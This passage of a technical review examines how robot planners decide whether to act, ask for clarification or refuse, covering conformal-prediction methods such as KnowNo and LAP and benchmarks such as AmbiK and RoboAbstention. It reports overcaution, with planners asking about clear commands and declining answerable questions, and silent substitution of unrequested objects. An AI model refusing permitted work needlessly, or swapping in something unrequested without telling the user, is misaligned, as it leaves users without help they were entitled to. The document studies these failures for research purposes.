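Telling the models to check the command first did not reliably help. With that instruction, π0-FAST completed the original task less often when the command was impossible (by 20.8 percentage points), but its success on valid commands fell by more (38.8 points). None of the eight models changed in the intended direction on all four measures of movement. An instruction that a planner can follow may be only additional unfamiliar text to a VLA, so it seems safer to detect impossible commands before they reach a VLA.

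The alternative is to train the vision-language-action model to say when it cannot carry out a command. In *Do What?*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) built a dataset that pairs workable commands with ones that refer to absent objects or conditions. They trained a model on it to detect the problem, explain or correct it in words, and suggest something else it could do. They report that detection accuracy improved by 58.89% over the baselines and successful responses to faulty commands by 27.89%. According to their project page, performance on feasible tasks did not decline.

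Part of the improvement probably comes from giving the model a way to answer, since an ordinary VLA can only move. Even so, the improvement means that the persistence Hou and colleagues observed comes at least partly from training on commands that always work. The published examples cover nine simulated tasks, though, so it is unclear how well the training carries over to faults the model has not seen.

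### Is a substitute helpful?

Someone who asks for a pen is usually happy enough with a pencil, so a robot that refused because it saw no pen would be tiresome. A robot would also be of little use if it never opened a drawer to look for one. Derner cites a 2026 user study by Horter and colleagues that, in his summary, found that people prefer a robot that tries something to one that refuses.

That preference doesn't settle what the robot should try. A request for oat milk may come from someone with a milk allergy, and a planner that substitutes cow's milk as the closest match would be making a serious mistake. The more specific the request, the more likely the detail matters. Derner's test includes 150 infeasible household commands that ask for absent variants of an object, such as a copper cup. When he reviewed them without seeing the intended labels, he chose to decline every time. These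 are one person's judgments on his own test, but they show that a near match is not always acceptable.

His error penalties help distinguish trying from improvising. For an infeasible command, the penalty is 3 for acting, 1 for asking and 0 for refusing. For a clear command, it is 0 for acting, 1 for asking and 4 for refusing. Suppose the robot is unsure only whether the requested cup exists, and p is the probability that it does. The expected penalties are then 3(1 − p) for acting, 1 for asking and 4p for refusing. The robot should therefore act if p is above 2/3, refuse if it is below 1/4, and ask in between.

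Derner also tried penalties that discourage refusals more. Refusing a clear command has a penalty of 8, while asking about an infeasible one has a penalty of only 0.5. By the same calculation, the robot should refuse only if p is below 1/15 and act only if p is above 5/7. The threshold for acting is slightly higher than before because the penalty for asking is lower. So if people dislike refusals, that is mainly a reason for the robot to ask more often.

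A good suggestion earns no credit under either set of penalties. "There is no copper cup. Will a ceramic one do?" counts as a question about an infeasible command, so it scores worse than a flat refusal. Most users would surely rather hear the question. Briggs and Wasylyshyn (2026) suggest in *Beyond Justification* that people may also judge a robot more trustworthy if it adds something constructive when it rejects a command.

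Announcing a substitute is important because it gives the user a chance to object. Before it moves, the robot says what is missing and what it proposes to use instead. If it makes the change silently, the user finds out only afterward. With a toy apple, finding out takes a second and the change does no harm. With the shower, the user may be in another room, waiting for clean clothes while the water runs.

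Mentioning the problem somewhere in the output is not enough. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the task was to pick up and stroke a cat. The model wrote that there was no cat and that the goal could not be fulfilled, then set a new goal of picking up a pair of trousers. If the robot's software passes on only the goal, the user just sees the robot pick up the trousers. Even a spoken announcement is of little use if the robot starts moving before the user can answer. For a minor action that is easy to undo, such as fetching a pencil, it may be fine to announce the change and carry on.

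A robot needs less permission to search, because it is still trying to do what the user asked, but the search needs a stopping point. GPT-5.4's plan to scan the desk for a note and pick it up "once found" does not include what to do if the robot never finds the note. VLN-NF, a navigation benchmark that Yeke and colleagues describe, tests this directly by requiring the agent to decide when to report that something was not found.

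The existing scores don't distinguish well between planners that announce a substitution and planners that make one silently. Under RoboAbstention's rules, a reply counts as abstaining if the robot proposes an alternative action, but as acting if it admits a limitation and then offers a workaround. "I can't see a real apple, so I'll bring the toy one instead" fits both rules. Chakraborty and colleagues' planners can only write goals or decline, so they cannot propose a substitute and wait for an answer.

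## How does conformal prediction decide when a robot should ask?

Planners rarely ask on their own, so several research groups have given them a rule for when to ask. Much of this work builds on KnowNo, a method from Ren, Dixit and colleagues' *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023). The planner lists several possible actions, and the robot asks if more than one scores above a threshold. Conformal prediction, a calibration procedure, sets the threshold so that the options above it include the right one with a chosen probability.

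### From a command to a set of options

Suppose the command is "put the cup on the table" and the scene has a white, a blue and a red cup. The model writes four possible next steps, with a few examples in the prompt to keep them distinct in meaning. The software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and labels it A to E. It then asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. The white cup might get 0.55, the blue cup 0.30, the red cup 0.08, a kettle 0.04 and the unlisted option 0.03.

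The method scores letters rather than whole sentences because a long sentence tends to have a lower probability than a short one, regardless of meaning. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences, the robot asked more often at the same target. For commands with unusual names for objects, the ask rate rose from 18% to at least 32%.

The software keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the user picks one, or stops the robot if none is right.

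### Where the threshold comes from

The developer first collects N commands with their scenes as calibration data and labels the right option for each. Computing the threshold then takes three steps.

1. For each calibration case, compute the nonconformity score, s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model had nearly ruled out the right answer.
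2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where ε is the error level the developer will accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q.
3. For a new command, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

With N = 400 and ε = 0.15, the rank is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341. If the 341st score is 0.82, the threshold is 0.18. The white cup (0.55) and the blue cup (0.30) both exceed the threshold and stay in the prediction set, so the robot asks which one the user means.

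If the new command comes from the same source as the calibration commands, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 401 positions in the ranking. The chance that it is no higher than the 341st score is therefore at least 341/401, or about 85%. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. A poor model gives the right options low probabilities, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more often.

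The 85% is an average over calibration sets as well as new commands. With an unlucky calibration set of 400, which would occur about once in a hundred times, the robot's prediction sets would contain the right option only about 81% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate to a stricter error level, so that the developer can be 99% confident of getting at least the promised rate. For a promised rate of 85%, the stricter error level is roughly 0.11, which corresponds to rank 357.

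Some commands have several acceptable answers, such as "Bring me a bag of chips" when any bag will do. For these commands, the calibration uses the acceptable option that the model rated highest, so the robot can fetch a bag without asking.

### Plans with several steps

The chance of getting every step right falls as a task gets longer. If a robot had an 85% chance of being right at each of three independent steps, it would get all three right only 61% of the time. But the steps aren't independent, because each action changes the scene in which the planner chooses the next one.

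Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole plan as one calibration case and score it by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. If the right actions had probabilities of 0.90, 0.35 and 0.70, the plan's nonconformity score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. They use these plan scores to set a threshold, which the robot applies at every step. If the right action with the lowest probability clears the threshold, the others do too, so the 85% now covers the entire plan. This method lowers the threshold, so the robot asks more questions.

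### KnowNo's results in 2023

Ren and colleagues ran most of their tests with PaLM-2L, a Google language model. In a simulator, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls in response to commands with unusual names ("receptacle"), vague numbers ("a few blocks") or vague positions ("next to"). With a target success rate of 85%, KnowNo asked about 18% of the commands with unusual names, 79% of those with vague numbers and 69% of those with vague positions. Overall, its success rate stayed closer to the target than that of any other method they tried.

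The closest comparison to KnowNo is Simple Set, which adds options from the most probable down until their total probability reaches the target. It uses the same scores as KnowNo but doesn't calibrate them. On two physical robots, Ren and colleagues adjusted Simple Set until it chose the right plan as often as KnowNo did, then compared how often each asked.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Ask rate |
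|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen errands, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of commands |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of commands |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked 14 percentage points less often in both tasks, but in the sorting task it still asked at least once in 92% of trials. Many of those questions were necessary, because the prompt gave only some of the user's likes and dislikes. In the kitchen, the robot planned more tasks correctly than it completed, because its skills worked only about 86% of the time. The guarantee covers the choice of action, and it assumes that the scene description is right, the skills work and the user answers correctly.

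Three other baselines did not use conformal prediction. One ran the model with 20 different prompts and counted how often each option was chosen. It did well at lower target success rates, but it needed 20 times the computation, and sometimes the right option was never chosen. Another prompted the model to list every plausible option, and succeeded on only 35% of commands with vague positions. The third prompted the model to label itself "certain" or "uncertain". This worked well at some success levels, but the developer could not choose the level.

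### A question doesn't mean the command is ambiguous

The robot asks when the model's probability is spread across several options, which also happens when a command is clear but the model distinguishes poorly between the options. Ren and colleagues reran the kitchen commands with GPT-3.5 instead of PaLM-2L, without the physical robot. GPT-3.5 chose the right plan as often as PaLM-2L but asked for help on 86% of the commands instead of 67%. The commands were the same, but GPT-3.5 favored options labeled D and E over those labeled A and B.

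*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reports an extreme case, in which a small Gemma model was given missions in a grid world, such as "pick up the yellow ball", with six possible actions at each step. To reach a 95% target, the untrained model had to keep all six actions every time, so it asked at every step. KnowNo's single threshold mixes the clarity of the task description with the model's familiarity with the task, so *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) estimates the two separately.

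The robot can also fail to ask when a command is ambiguous. One kitchen command was "Put the soda in the drawer", with a Coke and a Sprite on the counter and two drawers below. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. The trial counted as a success because the user happened to mean that. Ren and colleagues attribute the result to the model's bias towards top drawers. If users in the calibration data also tend to mean the top drawer, calibration will not correct this bias, and the robot will keep choosing that drawer without asking.

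An average can also hide large differences between kinds of command. If two-thirds of commands are clear and the robot handles 97% of those correctly, it could get only 61% of the ambiguous ones right and still average 85%. That average also includes cases in which the user supplied the answer, so the robot may be right less than 85% of the time when it acts without asking.

### When the home changes

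The rank argument holds only if new commands resemble the calibration commands. A robot calibrated in one kitchen may encounter different objects in another, or a user who phrases commands differently, and then the 85% no longer follows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, adds that this assumption is less plausible when an agent makes decisions in sequence.

Performance doesn't necessarily collapse in unfamiliar settings. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) tested KnowNo on 100 commands with unfamiliar objects and scenes. With a target of 85%, it succeeded on 80% using GPT-3.5 and 85% using GPT-4. The GPT-3.5 shortfall could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues calibrated their fine-tuned planner in one grid world and tested it in another with different objects, where it achieved 98.1% against a target of 95%. These results are encouraging,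 but a developer can't know in advance whether a planner will do as well in the next home.

Recalibrating is the obvious remedy. Labelling 400 cases took Ren and colleagues about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. They suggest that a robot could collect the examples by interacting with its user, but the user would have to say what they meant each time. Few users would do this 400 times, although a developer might manage with fewer examples and a more cautious threshold.

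### LAP: removing actions the robot cannot perform

Some options that trigger questions are ones the robot cannot carry out. If someone asks for a coffee cup and there isn't one, the model may still list "pick up the coffee cup" because the command contains those words. In *LAP, Using Action Feasibility for Improved Uncertainty Alignment*, Mullen and Manocha (2024) multiply each option's probability by a feasibility score before applying the threshold.

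They tried three such scores. The simplest is 1 if every object in the option is on the scene list and 0 otherwise. Another averages an image model's confidence that each object is present. The third is the probability the language model gives to "True" when asked whether the action is "possible and safe". Suppose the options of microwaving a metal bowl and a plastic bowl have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, and feasibility scores of 0.1 and 0.9. The products are 0.045 and 0.36. With a threshold of 0.18, only the plastic bowl remains, so the robot takes it without asking.

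At a 60% success rate on KnowNo's simulated tasks, LAP with GPT-4 asked for help on 8.9% of commands, compared with 30.1% for KnowNo. On a wheeled robot in a kitchen, where a person did the lifting, LAP asked on 42% of commands at a 70% success rate, compared with 63% for KnowNo. Both success rates are well below KnowNo's usual target of 85%. LAP also asked less often than KnowNo at most other success rates, but in the simulator, having the model label itself certain or uncertain came close to LAP at 77% success. Mullen and Manocha tried a range of thresholds instead of setting one by conformal prediction, so their results don't test a guarantee. A developer could add one by calibrating on LAP's multiplied scores.

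The scene-list score depends on an accurate list. When Mullen and Manocha had a vision-language model write the list for 20 scenes, it included nonexistent objects in four of them, and the image-based score helped to screen these out. LAP could also hide a problem from the user. If someone asks for a copper cup and there are only ceramic ones, removing the copper option may leave one ceramic cup above the threshold, and the robot would then substitute it without telling the user.

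### Introspective planning: reasoning from earlier cases

Liang and colleagues improve the probabilities by having the model reason before it scores the options. They start with 400 commands for which people have marked the valid options. For each command, the model is given the valid options and writes an explanation of why they are valid, which the software stores. When a new command arrives, the software adds the three stored commands with the most similar wording to the prompt, along with their explanations. The model then lists its options, reasons about them in the same style, and assigns the probabilities used in the conformal step.

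They tested the method with GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen commands, some involving safety hazards, at a target of 85%. They also tried a "direct" version, in which the model names the valid options itself, without a threshold.

| Measure | KnowNo | Introspective, conformal | Introspective, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended option in the set | 84.5% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| Ask rate | 77.5% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
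| Clear commands that drew a question | 51.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| Overconfident or wrong when certain | 35.3% | 21.6% | 3.8% |
| Set matches the valid options exactly | 37.5% | 58.0% | 93.0% |

KnowNo met its target almost exactly, but it asked about roughly half of the clear commands and was often wrong when it didn't ask. The written explanations removed most of these needless questions. Exact matches also matter to the user, because if someone wants a soda, a question that offers Coke, Sprite or an apple is a poor one even if it includes the right answer.

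The direct version asked slightly more often than the conformal one but did best on every other measure, although it has no guarantee. Its success rate was higher partly because the conformal version was set to target only 85%. The gap in exact matches probably arises because the conformal step is designed to capture the one option the user intended, whereas a good question should include every valid reading. Liang and colleagues also calibrated on complete sets of valid options, but the resulting sets were too large to be useful.

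Even without the stored explanations, GPT-4 Turbo identified exactly the valid options for 73.5% of commands when prompted to name them, and it asked questions on only 3.8% of the clear commands. The same kind of prompt was Ren and colleagues' weakest baseline in 2023, so the case for KnowNo's scoring method depends heavily on which model is used. The teams that developed LAP and introspective planning also measured the reported gains themselves, on commands much like KnowNo's.

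### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Wang and colleagues change the model instead of its prompt. They fine-tune it with a penalty for giving a wrong action enough probability to enter the prediction set, but only when the right action is already in the set. At a 95% target, their small Gemma model asked for help at 9.7% of steps and completed 49.8% of missions without help, compared with 12.7% and 41.2% after ordinary fine-tuning. Because the missions were clear, nearly all of the questions it no longer asked were probably unnecessary.

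*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. The system samples ten possible movements from the robot's controller, predicts the outcome of each and describes it in words. A vision-language model then scores the distinct outcomes, along with "none of the above". If one outcome remains, the robot acts, and if several options remain, it asks. If only "none of the above" remains, it requests a physical demonstration, because the user's answer wouldn't help a robot that can't do the task.

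Two other changes address ambiguity. First, the calibration uses the least probable valid option rather than the most probable, as in KnowNo, so the set has to include every valid reading. This penalizes the kind of guess KnowNo made about the soda. Second, the model lists what the user might have meant, estimates how likely each meaning is, and scores the outcomes under each one. For "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", it has to include the possibility that the user is left-handed, even if all ten sampled movements go to the right.

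Yuan and colleagues calibrated their method on 80 cases, half of them with ambiguous commands, and tested it on 40. It reached the 85% target with fewer questions than the alternatives that also reached it. Asking for clarification raised success on ambiguous commands by 15% over a version that always acted on the model's choice. The idea is promising, but that comparison was small, with only 20 ambiguous trials per task and two possible destinations in each.

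*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) extends the act-or-ask threshold to models that control movement directly, which have no list of options to score. A small trained predictor estimates how far the model's next movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot hands over to an expert when the estimate is too high.

To set the threshold, they run complete tasks with each candidate value and count the failures. A value qualifies only if it fails so few times that the result would be unlikely if its true failure rate were at the acceptable limit. The test is stricter when there are more candidates. For example, with 100 calibration tasks, ten candidates, a 15% limit on failures and at most a 10% chance of approving any bad value, a qualifying threshold can have at most six failures. The software then picks the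 qualifying value with which the robot needs the least help. The resulting guarantee covers failure of the whole task, including failures caused by bad movements, which KnowNo's guarantee does not cover.

In simulation, average task success was 9.2 to 11.2 percentage points higher with the option of expert help than for the same kind of model without it. Some increase is unsurprising when an expert can take over. The expert also helps during the task by correcting the robot's movements, which would not tell the robot which of three cups the user wanted.

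## Do uncertainty scores separate ambiguous commands from clear ones?

Conformal prediction sets a threshold on a model's probabilities, but it can't make those probabilities respond to ambiguity. To ask for clarification at the right moments, a robot needs an uncertainty score that is higher when a command lacks a detail needed to make it clear. AmbiK is the main test of this, and most of the methods Ivanova and colleagues tried on it triggered clarifying questions about as often when the command included that detail as when it didn't.

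### One kitchen, two wordings

AmbiK has 1,000 pairs of kitchen commands. Both commands in a pair come with the same list of objects, about 23 on average, and differ by as few words as possible. In one pair, the kitchen has a ceramic mug and a glass one. One command tells the robot to make coffee and pour it into "a ceramic mug", and the other says "a mug".

Pairing ambiguous and clear commands makes the test fairer because unrelated commands differ in many ways besides ambiguity. If the ambiguous commands came from cluttered kitchens and the clear ones from tidy kitchens, a score that only reflected clutter would seem to detect ambiguity well. Pairing also makes the test harder, since the score has to change in response to one missing adjective. Length is still a slight clue to which commands are ambiguous, as they average 21 words and the clear ones 26.

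The test is easier than real planning in one respect. The plans average about seven steps, but Ivanova and colleagues take the model straight to the step where the ambiguity arises. A robot in a real kitchen would have to detect without help that the pouring step involves a choice of mug.

### Ambiguous commands that don't need a question

The robot should ask about the 42% of ambiguous commands that depend on the user's preferences, such as which mug to use. It should rarely ask about the 42.5% that require common sense, such as knowing that bread goes in the toaster, or the 15.5% that require safety knowledge, such as knowing that buffalo wings need a microwave-safe plate.

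Ivanova and colleagues base this on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims, which hold that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and leave out what the listener already knows. Someone who asks for a salad doesn't mention washing the vegetables, but should say so if they want them unwashed.

Safety has its own category because a wrong guess can do more damage. Ivanova and colleagues also consider an obvious question more acceptable if it concerns safety, but their scoring counts a question about the plate as an error, just like a question about the toaster. Even a score that perfectly separated ambiguous commands from clear ones would not be enough to do well on AmbiK, because the robot should stay quiet on more than half of the ambiguous commands.

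### Four measures

Most of the measures are based on the options a method keeps after applying its threshold. As in KnowNo, the robot asks for help when more than one option remains.

- Intent coverage is the share of keywords from the intended action that appear in the options kept. If the user means the ceramic mug and the keyword is "ceramic", keeping only the glass mug scores 0% and keeping both mugs scores 100%.
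- Correct help rate is the share of commands on which the robot makes the right choice between asking and staying quiet. Asking which mug to use is correct, whereas asking how to toast bread is not.
- Set size correctness compares the options kept with the objects a person would hesitate between. It divides the number of objects in both sets by the number in either. If a person would hesitate between two mugs and the robot keeps those mugs and a milk glass, the score is 2/3, or 67%.
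- Ambiguity differentiation is the share of pairs in which the method keeps more options for the ambiguous command than for the clear one. Keeping two options for "a mug" and one for "a ceramic mug" counts as a success. So does keeping three and two, although the robot would then ask both times.

The correct help rate is meaningful only when broken down by type of command, because a robot that never asked for help would still score 79% across the full dataset. It would be right on all 1,000 clear commands and on the 580 ambiguous ones that need no question.

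### What five methods did

KnowNo and LAP both apply a conformal threshold to token probabilities, which LAP first multiplies by a feasibility score. LofreeCP, a conformal method that Su and colleagues published in 2024, needs no token probabilities. It samples many answers to the same prompt, then scores each answer by how often it appears, how close it is in meaning to other answers, and how widely the answers vary overall. Ivanova and colleagues were the first to use LofreeCP for robot commands.

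The other two methods are simple baselines from the KnowNo study. In Binary, the model proposes one action and then labels it "Certain" or "Uncertain", after seeing three labelled examples. In No Help, the model proposes one action and the robot never asks for help.

Ivanova and colleagues calibrated the conformal methods on 100 commands with a target of 80% and tested them on 800. The table gives the results for two of their four main models.

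| Method | Model | Ask rate, clear | Ask rate, preferences | Intent coverage, clear | Intent coverage, preferences | Ambiguity differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 2% | 16% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 52% | 50% | 36% | 17% | 40% |
| LAP | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 15% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 8% | 8% | 29% | 13% | 40% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 20% |
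| | Llama 3 8B | 75% | 77% | 44% | 29% | 44% |
| Binary | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 69% | 33% | 3% |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0% | 0% | 58% | 62% | 0% |
| No Help | Both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the robot typically asks either always or never. With KnowNo, it never asked when using GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and with LofreeCP and Llama 2, it asked about nearly every command. The methods between these extremes did not separate ambiguous commands from clear ones any better. With KnowNo and Llama 3, the robot asked about half of the commands of every type, and with LofreeCP and GPT-4, it asked slightly more often about clear commands than about preferences.

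No method reached 20% on set size correctness, even though a robot that confidently picked one of two mugs would score 50%. The methods must often have kept options that included none of the relevant objects, or else the scoring missed those objects. Either way, a question built from those options would not have helped the user much.

Binary covered the user's intent better than the conformal methods in most cases, but with GPT-4 it almost never labelled the clear command certain and its ambiguous partner uncertain. Its coverage also fell from 69% on clear commands to 33% on preferences, about the drop expected from guessing between two objects. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that Binary may be the more effective method, but the results support only the narrower claim that, with GPT-4, it was better at proposing a sensible action.

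### How much do these numbers say about the scores?

Ivanova and colleagues report conflicting figures for ambiguity differentiation. They write that only LofreeCP reaches 10%, but in their table KnowNo ranges from 16% to 40% across the four main models, while LAP reaches 40%, Binary 17% and LofreeCP 44%.

The table is more specific, but even its highest values may be noise. The measure counts how often the ambiguous command has the larger set, without accounting for how often the clear command does. If a method kept one, two, three or four options at random, the ambiguous command would have the larger set in 37.5% of pairs. KnowNo's 40% with Llama 3 is close to this chance rate, and its ask rates for clear and ambiguous commands were nearly identical.

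Some results are also hard to reconcile with each other:

- KnowNo with GPT-4 never asked, so it never kept more than one option. By the published definition, its ambiguity differentiation should then be 0%, not 16%.
- Binary's ask rate of 0% probably comes from the definition of asking. It keeps only one option, so it can't count as asking even when it answers "Uncertain".
- No Help and Binary use the same prompt to propose an action, yet No Help's intent coverage is 0% with every model.
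- In a side experiment with GPT-3.5, LAP's intent coverage on clear commands was 41%, compared with 2% in the main results.

The conformal methods also fell far short of their target of keeping the intended action about 80% of the time. Their intent coverage never exceeded 53%, even on clear commands. This measure counts keywords, which is not quite the same as checking for the right action, but the gap is large. One possible cause is that the model had to choose among four options it had written itself, without the "option not listed here" choice that the original KnowNo included. If none of the four was the intended action, no threshold could recover it.

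Ivanova and colleagues conclude that token probabilities are likely an inadequate measure of uncertainty. Their results better support the narrower claim that the setups they tested failed. A score could rank most ambiguous commands above their paired clear commands, yet the robot would still never ask for clarification if the threshold were badly set. AUROC on the raw scores would show whether this happened, but the published measures all depend on the options that remain after the threshold is applied.

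### KnowNo on its own commands

To check their version of KnowNo, Ivanova and colleagues ran it with GPT-3.5 on the 300 kitchen commands from the original study. KnowNo asked for help on 80% of them (85% according to their table) and succeeded on 79%. Ren and colleagues had reported that it asked for help on 86% and succeeded on 87% with an earlier version of GPT-3.5.

Ivanova and colleagues suspect that KnowNo did well there because the tasks are simple and uniform. Most have one step and only three or four objects, whereas AmbiK's kitchens are crowded and its commands need longer plans. They also blame overconfidence. GPT models often gave the top option far more probability than the others, so only one option remained and the robot didn't ask. They link this overconfidence to training on human feedback, as earlier studies had.

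Both explanations are plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate either one.

The other methods did badly on the same commands. LAP succeeded on 17% of them and LofreeCP on 14%, while Binary asked questions about 99%. LAP's result is suspicious because LAP starts from the same kind of probabilities as KnowNo and only reweights them by feasibility. The fall from 79% to 17% may be due more to the implementation than to the idea.

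### Newer models on AmbiK's commands

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 8B are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence of how well a current planner would do. Later studies have used AmbiK's commands with newer models, but to answer different questions.

Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, gave the preference commands to Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano. The models had to choose an action for a simulated user with fixed tastes. Given only the command, they matched the user's choice 50.3% of the time on average. A method that first asked about the user's tastes and turned the answers into rules reached 83.3%. Better models evidently still need to ask about tastes, because the command doesn't contain that information. The experiment doesn't show whether the models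 noticed that something was missing, since they always had to choose.

Derner comes closer to testing that. His household commands include 171 of AmbiK's preference pairs, mixed with unsafe and infeasible commands. He had Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 each classify every command ten times as clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. All ten answers agreed on 74% to 98% of the household commands he used for calibration, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. On the test commands, Gemma 4 without reasoning classified 199 as clear all ten times, but 38 of those were not labelled clear. A robot that asked for clarification only when the answers disagreed would not have asked about any of those 38.

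Token probabilities were available only for Gemma 4 without reasoning. When Derner used them to choose between acting, asking and refusing, the average penalty was 0.53 on household commands but only 0.02 in the production cell and delivery robot scenes. Combining the ten answers with the model's own ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk gave a household penalty of 0.36 or less for every model. The cell and delivery commands were easier for all the models. These averages also cover all four conditions, so they don't isolate ambiguity. Still, they suggest that token probabilities can be useful in some settings, which AmbiK's results alone would not suggest.

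### Why a model can be confident about an ambiguous command

One explanation, from studies of question answering, is that a single uncertainty score, like KnowNo's threshold, mixes gaps in the model's knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) with vagueness in the input (aleatoric uncertainty).

*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes two ways uncertainty scores mislead. One occurs when a question has N equally good answers. Each answer gets a probability of about 1/N, and the uncertainty score rises to log N even though any of them would do. A robot choosing among three interchangeable cups would give each a probability of about 0.33 and needlessly ask which one to use.

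Uncertainty scores can also stay low when a question is ambiguous, because the model may give a generic answer that fits several readings and is therefore very likely. In one AmbiK example, the command doesn't specify which food storage container to fill with honey, and the sample plan begins "Locate the food storage container". A planner could write that line with near certainty without having chosen between glass and plastic. Whichever part of the robot has to find the container would then have to make that choice.

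Sampling more answers doesn't necessarily help detect ambiguity. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that variation in a model's answers can be redundant or misleading, and proposes measuring the range of plausible interpretations instead. This also saves computation, because the model doesn't have to answer a question that the system may send back to the user. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), which concerns medical questions, cites earlier work in which scores from token probabilities, repeated sampling and model judges all became less reliable when the question was ambiguous.

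*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* applies a similar idea to robots. Its ambiguity prompt tells the model to list every object and location that fits the command, using common sense and ignoring far-fetched cases. For "give me something to drink" in a kitchen with Coca-Cola, Sprite and an apple, the list should contain both drinks but not the apple. Because the model lists options instead of choosing one, it can include Sprite even if it strongly favours Coca-Cola.

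A model that doesn't ask for clarification may still have recognized the ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested models on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, checking separately whether they judged a question ambiguous and whether they asked for clarification when answering it. The models recognized ambiguity but rarely asked about it.

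## Does prompting make planners notice unclear commands?

Prompting makes planners ask or decline far more often. Two models that had abstained on fewer than one in five faulty commands abstained on about nine in ten when the prompt included permission to abstain and a list of faults to look for. That test contained no clear commands, so it is much less certain that the models got better at telling faulty commands from clear ones.

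### Four kinds of prompt

Developers have tried four kinds of prompt, listed here from least to most effort, each with a paraphrased example.

- **Permission.** You may ask a question or decline if you have no good basis for acting.
- **A list of cases.** Ask if several objects fit the description, and decline if the object isn't in view.
- **Examples.** The command is to move the bottle, and there are two bottles. A good reply asks which one.
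- **Restating first.** Before planning, use the earlier conversation to replace words like "it" with the name of the object.

The first three only add text to the prompt, whereas restating may take a second call to the model. A developer can also tell the model how serious each kind of mistake is.

### Results on RoboAbstention

Yeke and colleagues tried three new prompts on 1,000 RoboAbstention commands. The table shows how often each model abstained.

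| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| Written policy | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| Examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
| Policy and examples | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The written policy tells the planner it may abstain and lists when it should, such as when a command could refer to several objects or depends on a preference the robot can't know. The examples prompt shows nine short cases, eight of which end in a question or refusal. It also gives permission to abstain, so the experiment doesn't test permission or examples alone. A single sentence of permission might account for most or little of the increase.

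The models and photographs were the same throughout. Much of the models' failure to ask questions or decline commands under the default prompt therefore came from its action-oriented instructions rather than from an inability to do either.

GPT-5.4 Mini improved less evenly than Gemini. With the written policy, it averaged 88.3% across all commands but about 82% when each of the eight categories counted equally. It must therefore have done worse on the whole in the smaller categories, which include ambiguous referents.

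### Better recognition or just more caution?

The test included no clear commands, so it couldn't measure how often the new prompts stop a robot from carrying out a command it should follow. Suppose 5 of every 100 household commands are faulty, and a prompt makes the robot abstain on 90% of those and on 20% of the clear ones. The robot would abstain about 24 times, 19 of them needlessly.

The prompts also name the faults that the benchmark tests. They include one abstention example for each of its eight categories, and some examples are close to the benchmark's own commands. One asks for the user's favourite snack, while the benchmark asks for a favourite drink. A developer can legitimately use the same list in a real robot, but the scores are weak evidence of how well a planner would notice faults that nobody thought to list.

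The examples also describe each scene in text that reveals the problem, for instance by mentioning two similar bottles. They therefore show the model how to respond to a problem, but not how to find one in a photograph.

A control with clear commands would be easy to add. The benchmark's program already has a list of the objects in each image, so it could write "pick up the red bowl" for images with only one red bowl and count how often the planner asks a question under each prompt.

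Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, did include such a control, though for questions about a home rather than commands. Their benchmark, AbstainEQA, pairs 1,636 questions that a robot can't answer from what it has seen with 1,636 that it can. They tested two prompts about abstaining, one coarse and one more detailed, in two settings. In the first, a small Qwen model answered from recorded views of the home, and in the second, a robot agent explored the home before answering. Because the two sets are the same size, the share of answerable questions declined can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

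| Setting | Prompt | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Accuracy of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded views | None | 29% | 9% | 60% |
| | Coarse | 76% | 58% | 59% |
| | Detailed | 62% | 41% | 60% |
| Exploring | None | 27% | 21% | 53% |
| | Coarse | 82% | 65% | 58% |
| | Detailed | 99% | 100% | 50% |

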